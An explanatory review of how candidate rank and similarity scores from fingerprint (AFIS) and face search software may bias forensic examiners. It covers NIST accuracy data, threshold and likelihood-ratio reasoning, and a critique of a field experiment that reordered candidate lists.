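# How candidate rank and algorithm similarity scores affect forensic examiners' decisions

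## How search systems rank candidates and what examiners do with the list

Police forces use software to search their databases of fingerprints and face photographs. A search begins with a trace of an unknown person, such as a smudged print on a window frame or a still from a shop camera. The software returns a candidate list of the entries it rates as most similar to the trace. The most similar entry usually comes first, and many systems show a similarity score beside each one. A human examiner then compares the candidates with the trace and decides whether any of them is its source.

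Examiners serve partly as a check on the software. But an examiner who works from a candidate list also sees the order of the images and often their similarity scores. If either changes the examiner's conclusion, the check is weaker than it looks, and the examiner could identify an innocent person or pass over the right one. An agency can hide the order or the scores and still show the other, so the evidence on each should be assessed separately.

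### A fingerprint from scene to conclusion

A latent print (called a mark in Europe) is a print left on a surface, often partial or smudged. Examiners search for its source with software called an Automated Fingerprint Identification System, or AFIS. Gibb and Riemen (2023) describe the usual process in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*. Someone photographs the print or lifts it from the surface, and an examiner judges whether it meets the agency's standard for searching. If the police already have a suspect with prints on file, the examiner compares those first and runs a search only if the comparison rules the suspect out or is inconclusive.

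The next step is encoding. The examiner turns the image upright and, if the ridge flow shows it, tells the system which finger or part of the palm to search. Either the examiner or the software marks the minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits, and their relative positions form a kind of map. A fully rolled exemplar, a print that police take from a known person under controlled conditions, can contain 40 to 100 minutiae, but a latent print may have far fewer.

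The AFIS compares the map with those in its database, computes a similarity score for each pair, sorts the candidates by score and returns those at the top. A candidate's rank is its place in that order, with the highest score at rank 1. Its displayed position is where it appears on the examiner's screen. The two are normally the same, but a system could shuffle the sorted candidates before showing them.

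Examiners typically compare the top 10 to 20 candidates, according to Gibb and Riemen. If none of them fits, an examiner may encode the print differently, for instance with features from only one area of a large palm print, and search again. Each new search raises the chance of finding the source but also returns a new set of lookalikes.

Many examiners compare prints using a procedure called ACE-V, which stands for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification (NIST, *Latent Print Examination and Human Factors*, 2012). NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also runs the main accuracy tests of search software. The examiner first studies the latent print and its usable detail, then compares it with an exemplar and reaches a conclusion, which a second examiner checks. The second examiner is often the more senior of the two, and Gibb and Riemen warn that a casual remark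 at the handover, such as calling the print an easy identification, can sway the check.

An examiner normally reaches one of three conclusions: identification (the two prints share a source), exclusion (they do not), or inconclusive (the examiner cannot tell). A false identification is a conclusion that prints from different sources share one, and it can put an innocent person under suspicion. A false exclusion is the opposite error, and an examiner reviewing a list may make it just by clicking past the right candidate. Researchers disagree over whether an inconclusive result on a usable pair should also count as an error, which makes some published error rates hard to compare.

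### The same route for a face

A face search starts from a probe image, the picture of the unknown person. The software finds the face, aligns it, and uses a neural network to turn it into a template, a string of numbers that represents the identity. It then compares that template with the stored ones to produce scores, and sorts the candidates by score to produce the list. Examiners have no minutiae to mark by hand, so they do almost all of their work after the search.

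Two groups review candidate lists. Facial examiners have long training, compare faces feature by feature, write up their reasoning and may testify in court. Facial reviewers have less training and go through the lists quickly to find leads. Experimental results from one group may not apply to the other, and results from student volunteers may be even less applicable to either.

Reviewing a candidate list should produce a lead, not an identification. The US Departments of Justice and Homeland Security (DOJ and DHS) advise police to treat face search candidates only as investigative leads, never as the sole basis for identification or probable cause. They also advise agencies to review the top candidates manually before choosing one. This advice depends on the reviewer not simply confirming the top-ranked candidate.

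### What a similarity score is

A similarity score is the number an algorithm computes for a pair of images, with higher scores for pairs that are more alike. It has no unit, and each vendor chooses its own scale. In NIST's ongoing test of latent print search, the Evaluation of Latent Friction Ridge Technology (ELFT), different vendors' algorithms search for the same prints among about 1.6 million people. For each algorithm, NIST calculates the threshold score that a false candidate reaches in only 1% of searches when the true source is absent. On 5,257 prints from the US Department of Defense, that threshold is 2,220,608 for Innovatrics (NIST, *ELFT Report Card innovatrics+0014*, 2026), about 2,265 for IDEMIA (NIST, *ELFT Report Card idemia+0008*, 2026), and 0.26 for ROC (NIST, *ELFT Report Card roc+0018*, 2026).

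Face recognition algorithms also score on different scales. NIST's Patrick Grother ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through several algorithms. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, reports that a 2025 algorithm gave the pair 0.4118, a strong match on its scale. Two algorithms from 2014 gave 0.562 and 2,521, and both scores were failures to match. An examiner who changes systems therefore has to relearn what counts as a high score.

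A score is also not the probability that two items match. That probability depends partly on how likely the source was to be in the database, and the two images contain no information about that. The Innovatrics figures show how much this matters. The true source scores above the 1% threshold in about 95% of the searches where it is in the database.

Suppose an agency runs 1,000 searches and the database holds the source for 500 of them. About 476 true candidates will clear the threshold along with 5 false ones, so a candidate above it is right 99% of the time. If the database holds the source for only 50 of the 1,000, the same algorithm and threshold let through about 48 true candidates and 10 false ones, and the figure drops to 83%. If the threshold is then loosened so that a false candidate reaches it in 10% of source-absent searches, the figure drops to about 34%. These figures ignore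 any wrong candidates that clear the threshold alongside the right one, which would lower them a little further.

A high score on a bad image can be weaker evidence than the same score on a good one. Grother shows that a face of only 32 by 24 pixels can produce a high score against a different person, and that false matches become more common as the head turns away from the camera. A bad image also gives the examiner less to go on besides the score.

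### Why there is always a top candidate

If police have never fingerprinted the person who left a print, the search still returns its usual list, with someone else at rank 1. This is called a source-absent list. It can also occur when the person is in the database but the stored exemplar is poor or the algorithm misses the match.

NIST uses this fact in its testing by running the searches against a database without the true source and recording the score at rank 1. With the Innovatrics algorithm and the Defense Department prints, a tenth of those searches gave a top candidate with a score of at least 1,564,871. About 4% of true sources that were in the database scored lower than that or did not make the list of 100. The scores of true sources and wrong candidates therefore overlap, and no cut-off separates them cleanly. A rank of 1 carries even less information than the score, because every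 list has a top candidate.

### What examiners see

List length is a policy choice. NIST requests 100 candidates in its latent print tests, while examiners usually compare 10 to 20 because comparisons take time. Grother describes two ways to run a face search. In the investigative mode there is no threshold, and a reviewer might get eight candidates with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. With a threshold of 3.0, the same search returns only one.

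The layout also varies. Face systems often show a grid of thumbnails, and an examiner can open a candidate next to the probe image. Fingerprint examiners view the latent print and the exemplar full-screen or on a split screen. Some products display the vendor's raw score, and some display a rescaled figure such as a percentage, which is easy to misread as a probability. Others show only the order. What an examiner sees depends on the product and the agency's settings. A few agencies, including the Dutch national police, have designed their workflow with the risk of bias in mind.

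NIST (2026) points out in a one-page guide to a latent print algorithm that examiners waste time on weak candidates if they ignore similarity scores. However, a threshold inside the software can filter out many of these candidates without anyone seeing the scores.

### How often the true source is at rank 1

In NIST's 2010 latent print test, the best system put the true source at rank 1 in 66.7% of searches. NIST's *ELFT-EFS Evaluation #1 Final Report*, from the same period, covers matchers from five vendors, with inputs ranging from the image alone to the image with a full set of marked features. Current rank-1 rates are much higher for some prints but not others.

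| Algorithm (NIST test, 2026) | Rank 1, 516 FBI prints | Rank 1, 5,257 Defense Department prints | Rank 1, 2,272 N2N prints | Anywhere in top 100, N2N prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovatrics, July | 98.3% | 97.0% | 74.9% | 78.5% |
| ROC, July | 98.1% | 96.7% | 66.3% | 71.7% |
| IDEMIA, May | 95.9% | 95.3% | 71.8% | 74.7% |

Much of the gap between the columns probably comes from how the prints were selected. The FBI set consists of solved prints, for which FBI examiners had confirmed the source, so it excludes prints that nobody could match. The N2N prints come from a fingerprint capture competition run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. According to NIST's *New ELFT Dataset* (2026), they have never been publicly released, so developers could not have tuned their software to them. Certified examiners had judged the N2N prints suitable for an automated search. For a difficult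 print in real casework, it may be fairer to expect a figure closer to 75% than 98%, though that is a guess from two kinds of test set.

Across all the sets, when the true source is on the list, it is nearly always at the top. Among prints whose source appears in the top 100, Innovatrics ranks it first for about 95% of the N2N prints and 99% of the Defense Department prints. NIST tested the algorithm in its one-page guide, from the Chinese vendor Hisign, on 285 of the FBI prints and found a rank-1 hit rate of 98.9%. Reviewing five ranks instead of one added only 0.4 percentage points. An examiner with a good system therefore has good reason to expect the true source at rank 1, if there is one to find.

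Not every agency has a good system. In *Friction Ridge Technology Evaluations at NIST*, Fiumara (2025) lists rank-1 hit rates from 14.5% to 96.2% on the Defense Department prints for the latest algorithms of twelve participants. Gibb and Riemen put the life of an AFIS at six to ten years, so some police forces probably use software well behind the algorithms in current tests.

Face search is even more accurate when the photographs are good. NIST (2020) attributed the gains of the preceding years to deep convolutional neural networks, which handle poor lighting and odd angles better. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that by February 2023 an Idemia algorithm was matching 99.88% of faces in the 12-million mugshot test. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gave a miss rate of 0.15% for NEC.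 This measure is stricter than rank 1 because the threshold allowed a false candidate in only one in a thousand source-absent searches. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August 2026 that it had placed first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, with galleries of up to 12 million people.

Unlike mugshots, probe images from street cameras are not posed. Grother says a leading algorithm will succeed every time under certain conditions, including that the person is in the database, the photograph is not too old and the image has limited quality problems. He placed his own 2004 portrait among 12 million others and searched for it with ten algorithms. Searches with several awkward photographs, including one in full profile, returned the portrait at rank 1 with a high score. For the hardest photographs, the results ranged from a weak hit at rank 1 to no hit in the first 50 ranks.

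### Larger databases and close non-matches

A close non-match is an item from a different source that is similar enough to mislead an examiner. Gibb and Riemen list database growth as a source of error because larger databases expose examiners to more close non-matches, and examiners err more often on these than on ordinary non-matches.

A larger database tends to contain more fingers that resemble a latent print by chance. Suppose one finger in ten million would resemble a given print beyond some level of similarity. A database of one million people holds ten million fingers, so it should contain about one such lookalike, and a database of ten million people should contain about ten. Either database contains at most one true source. Adding people can raise the score of the best wrong candidate but never lower it. Because the software selects the most similar entries, the lookalikes gather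 at the top of the list.

Nobody can say precisely how common such lookalikes are for a particular print. *Latent Fingerprint Examination*, a 2017 review by Thompson, Black and colleagues for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, found convincing evidence that ridge patterns vary greatly between people, but no adequate basis for assessing how rare a given set of features is. For faces, Grother names twins and siblings as one cause of high scores between different people, and notes that twins, triplets and other multiples made up 3.2% of US births in 2022.

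Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves, so that it replaces one's own judgment. An examiner shows this bias by calling a close non-match an identification because it ranked first or had a high score, when they would have excluded it or found the comparison inconclusive if they had seen only the two images.

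## Theory: why rank and score could change a comparison decision

In 2010 the cognitive scientist Itiel Dror and the legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin argued, in *The use of technology in human expert domains*, that fingerprint search software changes the examiner's job as well as speeding it up. An examiner who compares a latent print with the prints of a few suspects will rarely see a close non-match, but a search tends to find them because it looks for the most similar prints. Similarity that is enough to identify a suspect may therefore not be enough to identify a candidate from a search.

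Dror and Wertheim (2011, *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*) noted that no guidelines covered how examiners should adjust their decision threshold when they use an AFIS. The ACE-V procedure lists the steps of a comparison but has no standard for how similar two prints must be (Thompson, 2023, *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*). Some US examiners use an informal minimum of 7 to 12 corresponding minutiae (Busey, Heise and colleagues, 2021, *Characterizing missed identifications and errors in latent fingerprint comparisons using eye-tracking data*). When a threshold is unwritten, it can shift without the examiner noticing.

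### How a list could change the decision

The simplest possibility is that examiners spend less time on lower-ranked candidates. They would then miss identifications far down the list, but make no extra false identifications at the top. Busey and colleagues tracked the eyes of 121 examiners over 1,444 difficult comparisons. When an examiner failed to identify a pair that most others had identified, the comparison tended to be shorter and the examiner had looked at fewer regions of the prints. However, these examiners were not working through ranked lists, and a comparison may have been short because the examiner had already decided that the prints differed. To separate cause from effect, an experimenter has to show the same candidate at different positions in the list.

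Examiners may also stop once they have found a match. This saves time when the match is right, but when it is wrong, the true source may be further down the list, where the examiner never sees it. If stopping early is the cause, examiners should miss sources ranked below an identification, but none on lists where they identify nobody. Stopping early depends only on the order of viewing, so it would still happen on a shuffled list.

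Some examiners may be more inclined to stop than others. In *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts*, Aggadi, Coon and Busey (2025) gave 56 working examiners borderline pairs and a questionnaire on their need for closure, the wish for a firm answer. Examiners with a greater need for closure made more identifications. All the pairs shared a source, so the extra identifications were correct, and the experiment cannot show whether the same examiners would make more false identifications. The instructions also described every exemplar as the first candidate from a search of a million records, so the measured thresholds may already include any effect of being at rank 1.

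That effect could be a lower threshold for identifying the top candidate. An examiner who would call a pair inconclusive at position 8 might call the same pair an identification at position 1. A lower threshold would produce more identifications of top candidates, both true and false, and fewer inconclusive results. If the true source isn't on the list, all of the extra identifications would be false.

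A threshold might fall in this way because examiners have learned to expect matches at rank 1. Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022), in *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*, had 224 people judge 100 pairs of fingerprints each and told them after every pair whether they were right. About half were forensic science students and the rest had no training. Some participants saw 50 mated pairs, in which both prints came from the same source, and others saw 90. Those who saw 90 called 70% of the nonmated pairs matches, against 45% in the other group, and missed 13% of the mated pairs, against 29%. The two groups were equally good at telling mated from nonmated pairs, but the group that saw more mated pairs was readier to answer "match". The students were as susceptible to this effect as the untrained participants, and having people rate the prints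 region by region did not reduce it.

The effect also runs in the other direction. In Growns and Kukucka's *The prevalence effect in fingerprint identification*, people were more likely to miss mated pairs when those pairs were rare. An examiner using a good AFIS meets both situations on the same screen, because matches are common at position 1 and very rare at position 10. If examiners learn to expect this pattern, they should make more false identifications at the top of the list and miss more matches lower down. The effect should be larger with better software and should fade if the displayed order stops predicting where matches appear. However, participants in these experiments did not have to learn a separate expectation for each list position, and examiners in casework seldom find out whether they were right. Experience would also do little to correct the habit, since an examiner who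 accepted every rank-1 candidate from a good system would usually be right.

Finally, the list could change what the examiner sees in the latent print. Gibb and Riemen warn of circular reasoning, in which the examiner works back from the clear exemplar to the latent print and finds features that may not be there. For example, the examiner might read a smudge as a ridge ending because the exemplar has one in that spot. A high score gives the examiner a reason to look for agreement. If the examiner reasons this way, the markings on the latent print should change after the exemplar appears, which a lowered threshold would not cause.

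The order of the candidates alone can trigger any of these effects. Scores also show how far apart the candidates are. A very high score at rank 1 could make an examiner more lenient, while a low one suggests that the source is not in the database and could make the same examiner more careful. In theory, showing scores could cause false identifications on some source-absent lists and prevent them on others. Dror and Wertheim found that the position of the matching print affected working examiners but its score did not.

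### The case for using rank

Some of these habits may be reasonable. If the true source is usually at rank 1, an examiner who ignores rank throws away information.

Suppose the true source is at rank 1 in 70% of an agency's searches, spread evenly across ranks 2 to 15 in another 10%, and absent from the list in the remaining 20%. Before anyone compares the prints, the odds that the rank-1 candidate is the source (the prior odds) are 70 to 30, or about 2.3. Ranks 2 to 15 each hold the source in about 0.7% of searches, so the prior odds at rank 10 are about 0.007.

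The comparison then gives a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed similarity is if the prints share a source than if they do not. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds. If the likelihood ratio is 1,000 for either candidate, the posterior odds are about 2,300 at rank 1 and about 7 at rank 10. An examiner who identified every such candidate would be wrong about once in 2,300 cases at rank 1 and about once in 8 at rank 10. To be as sure of the rank-10 candidate as of the rank-1 candidate, the examiner would need a likelihood ratio of about 324,000 at rank 10.

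The gap narrows as the examiner works down the list. If the examiner has correctly ruled out the first nine candidates, the prior odds at rank 10 rise to about 0.03 and the posterior odds to about 30, still far below the figure for rank 1. A rational examiner would therefore require more evidence for lower-ranked candidates, and an experimenter could mistake this for bias.

In *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, Albright, Baltimore and colleagues (2023) describe a persistent counterargument that context makes forensic decisions more accurate. This argument is stronger for rank than for most other context. Thompson objects that examiners are badly placed to judge the rest of a case because they hear about it from police and prosecutors, whose account may be incomplete or slanted. But an agency can measure how often its own software puts the true source at rank 1. It would have to use its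 own searches, because the prior odds depend on how often the source is absent. If the source were absent in 80% of searches instead of 20%, and the remaining searches were divided in the same proportions, the prior odds at rank 1 would be only about 0.2.

### Counting the same features twice

The weak point in the example is the likelihood ratio of 1,000. The software put the candidate at rank 1 because its minutiae lie in much the same places as those in the latent print. The examiner then sees the same similarity when comparing the prints, so this observation largely repeats the information the software used to rank the candidate.

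An examiner can do the calculation correctly in two ways. One is to start from the odds before the search, when the candidate's finger was one among millions, and use a likelihood ratio that compares the true source with a random finger. The other is to start from the odds of 2.3 after the search, but then the likelihood ratio must compare the true source with the wrong candidates that reach rank 1, which look much more like the latent print than a random finger does. Combining the odds of 2.3 with a likelihood ratio for random fingers counts the minutiae twice.

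The difference can be large. Suppose one random finger in 1,000 would look as similar as this candidate does, but one in 20 wrong candidates at rank 1 would. If the true source always looked this similar, the likelihood ratio would be 1,000 against random fingers but only 20 against wrong rank-1 candidates. The posterior odds would fall from about 2,300 to about 47. Candidates at rank 10 need a similar correction, because the search selected them too, so the rank-1 candidate is probably still more likely than they are to be the source. But examiners should be much less sure that it is the source than the first calculation implied.

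The overlap is only partial because examiners also use details, such as creases and scars, that an algorithm may ignore. The right likelihood ratio therefore lies somewhere between the two, and an examiner can hardly work it out by eye.

Thompson describes a test from the US National Commission on Forensic Science for what examiners should know. Information is relevant to the task if it changes how probable the observed patterns are, given that the prints do or do not share a source. A confession is irrelevant because it doesn't affect how similar two prints from different people will look. Rank is relevant because wrong candidates at rank 1 look more similar than wrong candidates in general, which is a reason to be stricter with the top candidate. The only reason to be more lenient comes from the prior odds, which the Commission leaves to police, prosecutors and jurors.

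A court may also misunderstand what the examiner's conclusion rests on. Jurors form their own view of the other evidence and need the examiner to tell them how much the comparison adds. If the examiner has already used rank to reach an identification, jurors who hear that the database put the defendant first will count the search result twice. Thompson discusses the general problem as the "criminalist's paradox", in which using outside information can make examiners right more often but verdicts less accurate. A detective deciding whom to interview first, by contrast, wants the best overall estimate, which should include rank.

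### What a small shift in the threshold does

Signal detection theory separates an observer's ability to tell two things apart (sensitivity) from the observer's readiness to report one of them. Albright (2022), in *How to make better forensic decisions*, gives the example of a phone vibrating in a pocket. Someone expecting an important call reacts to the faintest buzz, so they miss fewer calls but check the phone more often when no one has called. The expectation lowers their threshold for reacting without changing their sensitivity.

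For fingerprints, the theory treats perceived similarity as a single scale. Mated pairs tend to score higher on it than nonmated pairs, but the two groups overlap. The examiner makes an identification above an upper threshold, an exclusion below a lower one, and an inconclusive decision in between.

Thompson fitted this model to the answers of US examiners in a large accuracy study by Ulery and colleagues. The nonmated pairs form a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the mated pairs one with a mean of 3.52 and a standard deviation of 1.54. The examiners' threshold was 2.97 for identification and 1.21 for exclusion. The table gives Thompson's likelihood ratios for an identification at three thresholds and false identifications calculated from the curves. Its last column assumes, for illustration, that wrong candidates at rank 1 look one standard deviation more similar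 than ordinary nonmated pairs.

| Identification threshold | Likelihood ratio of an identification (Thompson) | False identifications per 10,000 ordinary nonmated pairs | False identifications per 10,000 wrong rank-1 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.97 | about 500 | 15 | 244 |
| 2.75 | about 250 | 30 | 401 |
| 2.00 | 39 | 228 | 1,587 |

Lowering the threshold by less than a quarter of a standard deviation doubles the false identifications of ordinary nonmated pairs. The threshold is in the thin tail of the nonmated curve, so a small shift adds many pairs relative to the few already above it. True identifications are already common, so they rise by a much smaller proportion. For wrong rank-1 candidates, the same shift multiplies false identifications by only about 1.6 but adds 157 per 10,000 pairs, compared with 15 for ordinary nonmated pairs. If the source is absent from the list, there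 are no true identifications to offset these errors.

In 10,000 searches by the agency in the earlier example, 7,000 rank-1 candidates are the true source and 3,000 are not. On the same assumptions, lowering the threshold for rank 1 from 2.97 to 2.75 adds about 360 correct identifications and about 47 false ones, a ratio of roughly eight to one. The change is therefore worthwhile only if identifying an innocent person is less than about eight times as bad as missing a guilty one. It is not worthwhile under the traditional maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be convicted.

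Thompson also built a simple model of a court that hears one eyewitness and one forensic examiner. Lowering the examiner's identification threshold from 3 to 2, with a matching drop in the exclusion threshold, raised the conviction rate from 62.4% to 74.4% for guilty suspects and from 1.6% to 6.3% for innocent ones. Thompson then scored the outcomes, counting a false conviction as ten times as bad as a false acquittal. The strictest threshold scored best when 10% of suspects were guilty, and the loosest scored best when 90% were.

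Albright and colleagues treat Thompson's analysis as an answer to the claim that context improves accuracy. The analysis shows that a lower threshold puts each innocent suspect at greater risk, however many of the other suspects are guilty. But it also shows that a lower threshold can improve the overall result when most suspects are guilty, which is close to what defenders of context mean. Thompson's case against adjusting the threshold therefore rests partly on a legal tradition of protecting the innocent even when this makes overall results somewhat worse. The court model is meant to illustrate the principle, and its conviction rates are not estimates for any real court.

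A threshold shift of similar size matters less lower on the list. If an examiner becomes more willing to exclude the candidate at rank 10 and raises the exclusion threshold from 1.21 to 1.46, the share of true sources wrongly excluded rises from about 7% to about 9%.

Circular reasoning fits into the model differently because it raises the perceived similarity of the pair without changing the threshold. Either change could produce the same number of false identifications, so a researcher would need the examiner's markings as well as the conclusions to tell which had happened.

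### Turning a score into a likelihood ratio

An agency could give the search result a defined weight by converting the similarity score into a likelihood ratio. Ramos, Haraksim and Meuwly (2016), in *Likelihood ratio data to report the validation of a forensic fingerprint evaluation*, describe how the Netherlands Forensic Institute did this with a Motorola AFIS. The method needs two sets of scores, one from comparisons of prints that share a source and one from comparisons of prints that do not. The likelihood ratio is the frequency of a score in the first set divided by its frequency in the second. If 4% of same-source comparisons and 0.01% of different-source comparisons score in a narrow band, a score in that band has a likelihood ratio of 400.

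For the same-source scores, the researchers used simulated latent prints with eight minutiae from 26 people, each compared with the finger that made it. For the different-source scores, they compared the latent print from the case with 200,000 fingerprints from the Dutch police database. The different-source scores therefore depend on the case print, and the same score can produce different likelihood ratios for different latent prints, because wrong fingers may reach that score more often with some prints than with others.

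Ramos and colleagues note that developers build AFIS scores to pick out candidates. The Motorola system's scale shows why such a score should not be read as a measure of evidence. The software compares prints in up to three stages. A pair that fails the first quick check scores −1, a pair that drops out at the second stage scores between 0 and 300, and only pairs that go through the full comparison score above 300. The system calculates each range differently, so a score of 600 does not mean twice the similarity of 300, or twice the evidence. The researchers had to model the ranges separately before combining them.

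They tested the result on 58 latent prints from real cases, using a measure on which 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than having no evidence. With eight minutiae, the method scored 0.165 on the case prints and 0.14 on the simulated ones. However, examiners had decided which finger each case print came from, so any mistakes they made would be counted as correct. A different AFIS would need its own calibration.

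Ramos and colleagues suggest that such a likelihood ratio could help examiners who are unsure about a comparison. But even after calibration, the algorithm and the examiner rely largely on the same minutiae, so multiplying the calibrated ratio by the examiner's own would count those minutiae twice. The different-source scores also come from comparing a latent print with database fingers in general, whereas the candidate at rank 1 was selected because it scored highest.

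## Field experiment: reordered fingerprint candidate lists in routine casework

Most of what researchers know about the effect of rank on fingerprint examiners comes from a single experiment. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues gave 23 latent print examiners 3,680 AFIS lists as part of their normal casework and varied where the matching print appeared. They described the experiment in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012). The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, began funding Dror and Wertheim in 2009, for a total of $348,770, and received their report in 2011.

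The position of the matching print affected the examiners' decisions, but its similarity score did not. Examiners were more likely to miss a match that was low on the list, and when they identified the wrong print, it was more likely to be near the top. The experiment is good evidence that a low position causes missed matches, but much weaker evidence that a high position causes false identifications, because the wrong prints at the top of a list are usually also the most similar.

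### What the examiners received

The lists contained 55,200 candidates in all, with an average of 160 lists per examiner and 15 candidates per list. Only some lists included the matching print, which Dror and Wertheim put at the very top, near the top, near the bottom or at the very bottom.

Examiners received these lists as normal casework, which is important because they may be more careful than usual when they know they are taking a test. Asking them whether rank influences them would be even less reliable than a test. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2017) concluded in its fingerprint review that people have little insight into what has swayed their judgment, so an examiner may sincerely but wrongly report ignoring the order of a list.

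Including lists without a match also made the task more realistic. CSAFE (2025), a US research centre for forensic statistics, reports a study in which the correct source appeared among the top ten AFIS results 41.7% of the time. The rate expected from the quality of the prints was 53.4%. At the lower rate, more than half of ten-candidate lists would not include the true source.

### Missed matches low on the list

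An examiner can miss a match by excluding it or by calling it inconclusive, and Dror and colleagues found that the match's position in the list affected both errors. The abstracts of the paper and the report don't give error rates for each position, so they don't show how large the effects were.

Position is a convincing cause of differences in miss rates because the researchers chose where the matches appeared. In ordinary casework, a match at rank 12 is usually there because the latent print is poor or the algorithm found little agreement, and the examiner may miss it for the same reason. Moving the matches removes this link between rank and difficulty. Unless the harder prints happened to end up at the bottom, a higher miss rate there must come from the position itself or something that goes with it, such as having already compared a dozen other candidates.

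Examiners also miss many matches when there is no candidate list, so a candidate's position on a list could affect many decisions. In the accuracy study by Ulery and colleagues, as described by AAAS, 169 examiners compared one latent print with one exemplar at a time. When the two prints came from the same source, examiners judged the latent print to have no value in 29.3% of cases and called another 33.5% inconclusive. They gave a firm answer on the remaining pairs and wrongly excluded 14% of them, about 5% of all same-source pairs.

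Seven months later, 72 of the examiners judged their pairs again and repeated only 30% of their false exclusions. Many of the original errors therefore came from comparisons that the same examiner could decide either way. Even a small influence from the candidate's position could change such a decision.

The signal detection model from the previous section can illustrate what that push might look like. With Thompson's thresholds, examiners identify about 64% of mated pairs, call 29% inconclusive and exclude 7%. If an examiner raises only the exclusion threshold for candidates low on the list, some borderline pairs move from inconclusive to exclusion, so false exclusions increase but inconclusive results decrease. For both errors to increase, the examiner must also become less willing to identify, or must perceive less of the actual similarity. Raising both thresholds by a quarter of a standard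 deviation would give about 58% identifications, 33% inconclusive results and 9% exclusions. These figures show how large an effect a modest shift could have, and are not estimates from the experiment.

Comparison time may be part of the explanation. Dror and Wertheim report that position affected examiners "especially for lower comparison time". This could mean that examiners spent less time on matches in low positions, or that position mattered most in comparisons that were already quick. The first reading fits the link Busey and colleagues found between missed identifications and shorter comparisons. In this experiment, though, the researchers controlled the match's position, which may have led examiners to hurry.

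However, even this would not prove that examiners missed matches because they hurried. An examiner who does not expect a match at position 14 might look more briefly and also demand more similarity before making an identification. Giving the examiner more time would help with the brief look but not necessarily with the stricter standard.

The four placements could help separate these explanations. If examiners have learned that matches are nearly always at rank 1, performance should drop sharply between there and the next few positions. If they tire or lose interest as they work down the list, it should decline gradually toward the bottom. Without the rates for each placement, a finding that position matters is compatible with either pattern.

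The experiment may understate the effect in casework, for two reasons. First, a match that the algorithm would have ranked first is just as clear after it is moved to the bottom of the list, so it should stand out from the weaker candidates around it. A match that the algorithm itself ranks low is usually less clear. Second, the examiners could have learned that these lists were unusual. If the researchers divided the matches equally among the four placements, half were in the lower part of the list, where matches are normally rare. Examiners who noticed this would have had a reason to look more carefully at low positions.

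The number of matches an agency misses because of list position depends on how often the true source is on the list but not at the top. In the earlier example, this happens in 100 of every 1,000 searches, so each percentage point that position adds to the miss rate for those sources means one more missed identification per 1,000 searches. There would be fewer such misses with the best current software, which leaves fewer true sources in low positions.

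Nobody is likely to catch these misses later. AAAS notes that a second examiner typically verifies the first examiner's identifications. If the first examiner excludes the true source at position 14 and identifies nobody, the second has nothing to verify, and the search looks the same as one where the source was never in the database.

### False identifications near the top

Dror and colleagues found that false identifications were more likely at the top of the list, and that some occurred even though the correct match was further down. An examiner who wrongly identifies a close non-match at position 2 may stop there and never see the correct match at position 14. An examiner who continues may still dismiss the correct match because they believe they have already found the source of the latent print.

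Some of this pattern would appear without any bias towards the top. An examiner who correctly identifies the print at position 1 has little reason to identify another, so false identifications will mostly occur on lists where the match is lower down or missing. If the match is at the bottom, any false identification on that list must be of a candidate above it.

The pattern also means that some missed matches may have resulted from false identifications. These are probably a small share, since examiners in the study by Ulery and colleagues made far fewer false identifications than false exclusions.

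A bigger problem is that the wrong candidates barely moved. Both abstracts describe moving only the matching print. If the other candidates stayed in the algorithm's order, each shifted by at most one place. The table shows this for a shortened list with one match and four wrong candidates, labeled from A (most similar) to D (least similar).

| Displayed position | Match at the very top | Match near the top | Match near the bottom | Match at the very bottom |
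|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Match | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | Match | B | B |
| 3 | B | B | C | C |
| 4 | C | C | Match | D |
| 5 | D | D | D | Match |

Candidate A is always first or second on the list, and candidate D is always fourth or fifth. If examiners wrongly identify A more often than D, the reason could be A's position or its greater similarity to the latent print. Separating these explanations would require lists with A at the bottom or D at the top, and the experiment has none.

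Even the one-place shift does not isolate the effect of rank. A is always first on source-absent lists and drops to second place only when the match is directly above it. An examiner who has just found the match will probably reject A whatever its position.

Similarity alone could strongly concentrate false identifications at the top of a candidate list. Suppose that on source-absent lists of 15, the candidate at position 1 looks one standard deviation more similar than an ordinary nonmated pair, and that this advantage shrinks evenly to 0.3 standard deviations at position 15. An examiner who compares every candidate and applies Thompson's identification threshold of 2.97 to all of them has no position bias, but would still make about 56% of their false identifications in the top five positions and only 15% in the bottom five. To show position bias, a researcher would have to find a greater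 concentration than similarity can explain.

A later paper, *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, states that the fingerprint team randomized the order of the search results before giving them to examiners. With full randomization, the most similar wrong candidate would have been as likely to appear at position 15 as at position 1, so any excess of false identifications at the top would have been an effect of position. But the original abstracts mention only that the matching print was moved, so the team may not have shuffled the other candidates.

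The evidence on false identifications is also more limited than the total of 55,200 comparisons suggests. Each list held at most one match, so at least 51,520 of the candidates were nonmatching. Thompson's model gives a rate of about 15 false identifications per 10,000 ordinary nonmated pairs. At that rate, these candidates would produce about 77 false identifications, or three or four per examiner. The real number could well be higher, because candidates from a search are harder than ordinary nonmated pairs. Even so, one or two careless examiners could account for much of the total, and their habits would then determine how the errors were distributed across list positions.

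For this reason, the number of examiners who made false identifications matters as much as the number of errors. If 15 of the 23 examiners made such errors, mostly at the top of the list, the pattern is probably common in the profession, but if only two did, it may be a problem of individual competence. The abstracts do not report how many did. This concern is weaker for missed matches because they are common. In the study by Ulery and colleagues, 85% of examiners made at least one false exclusion.

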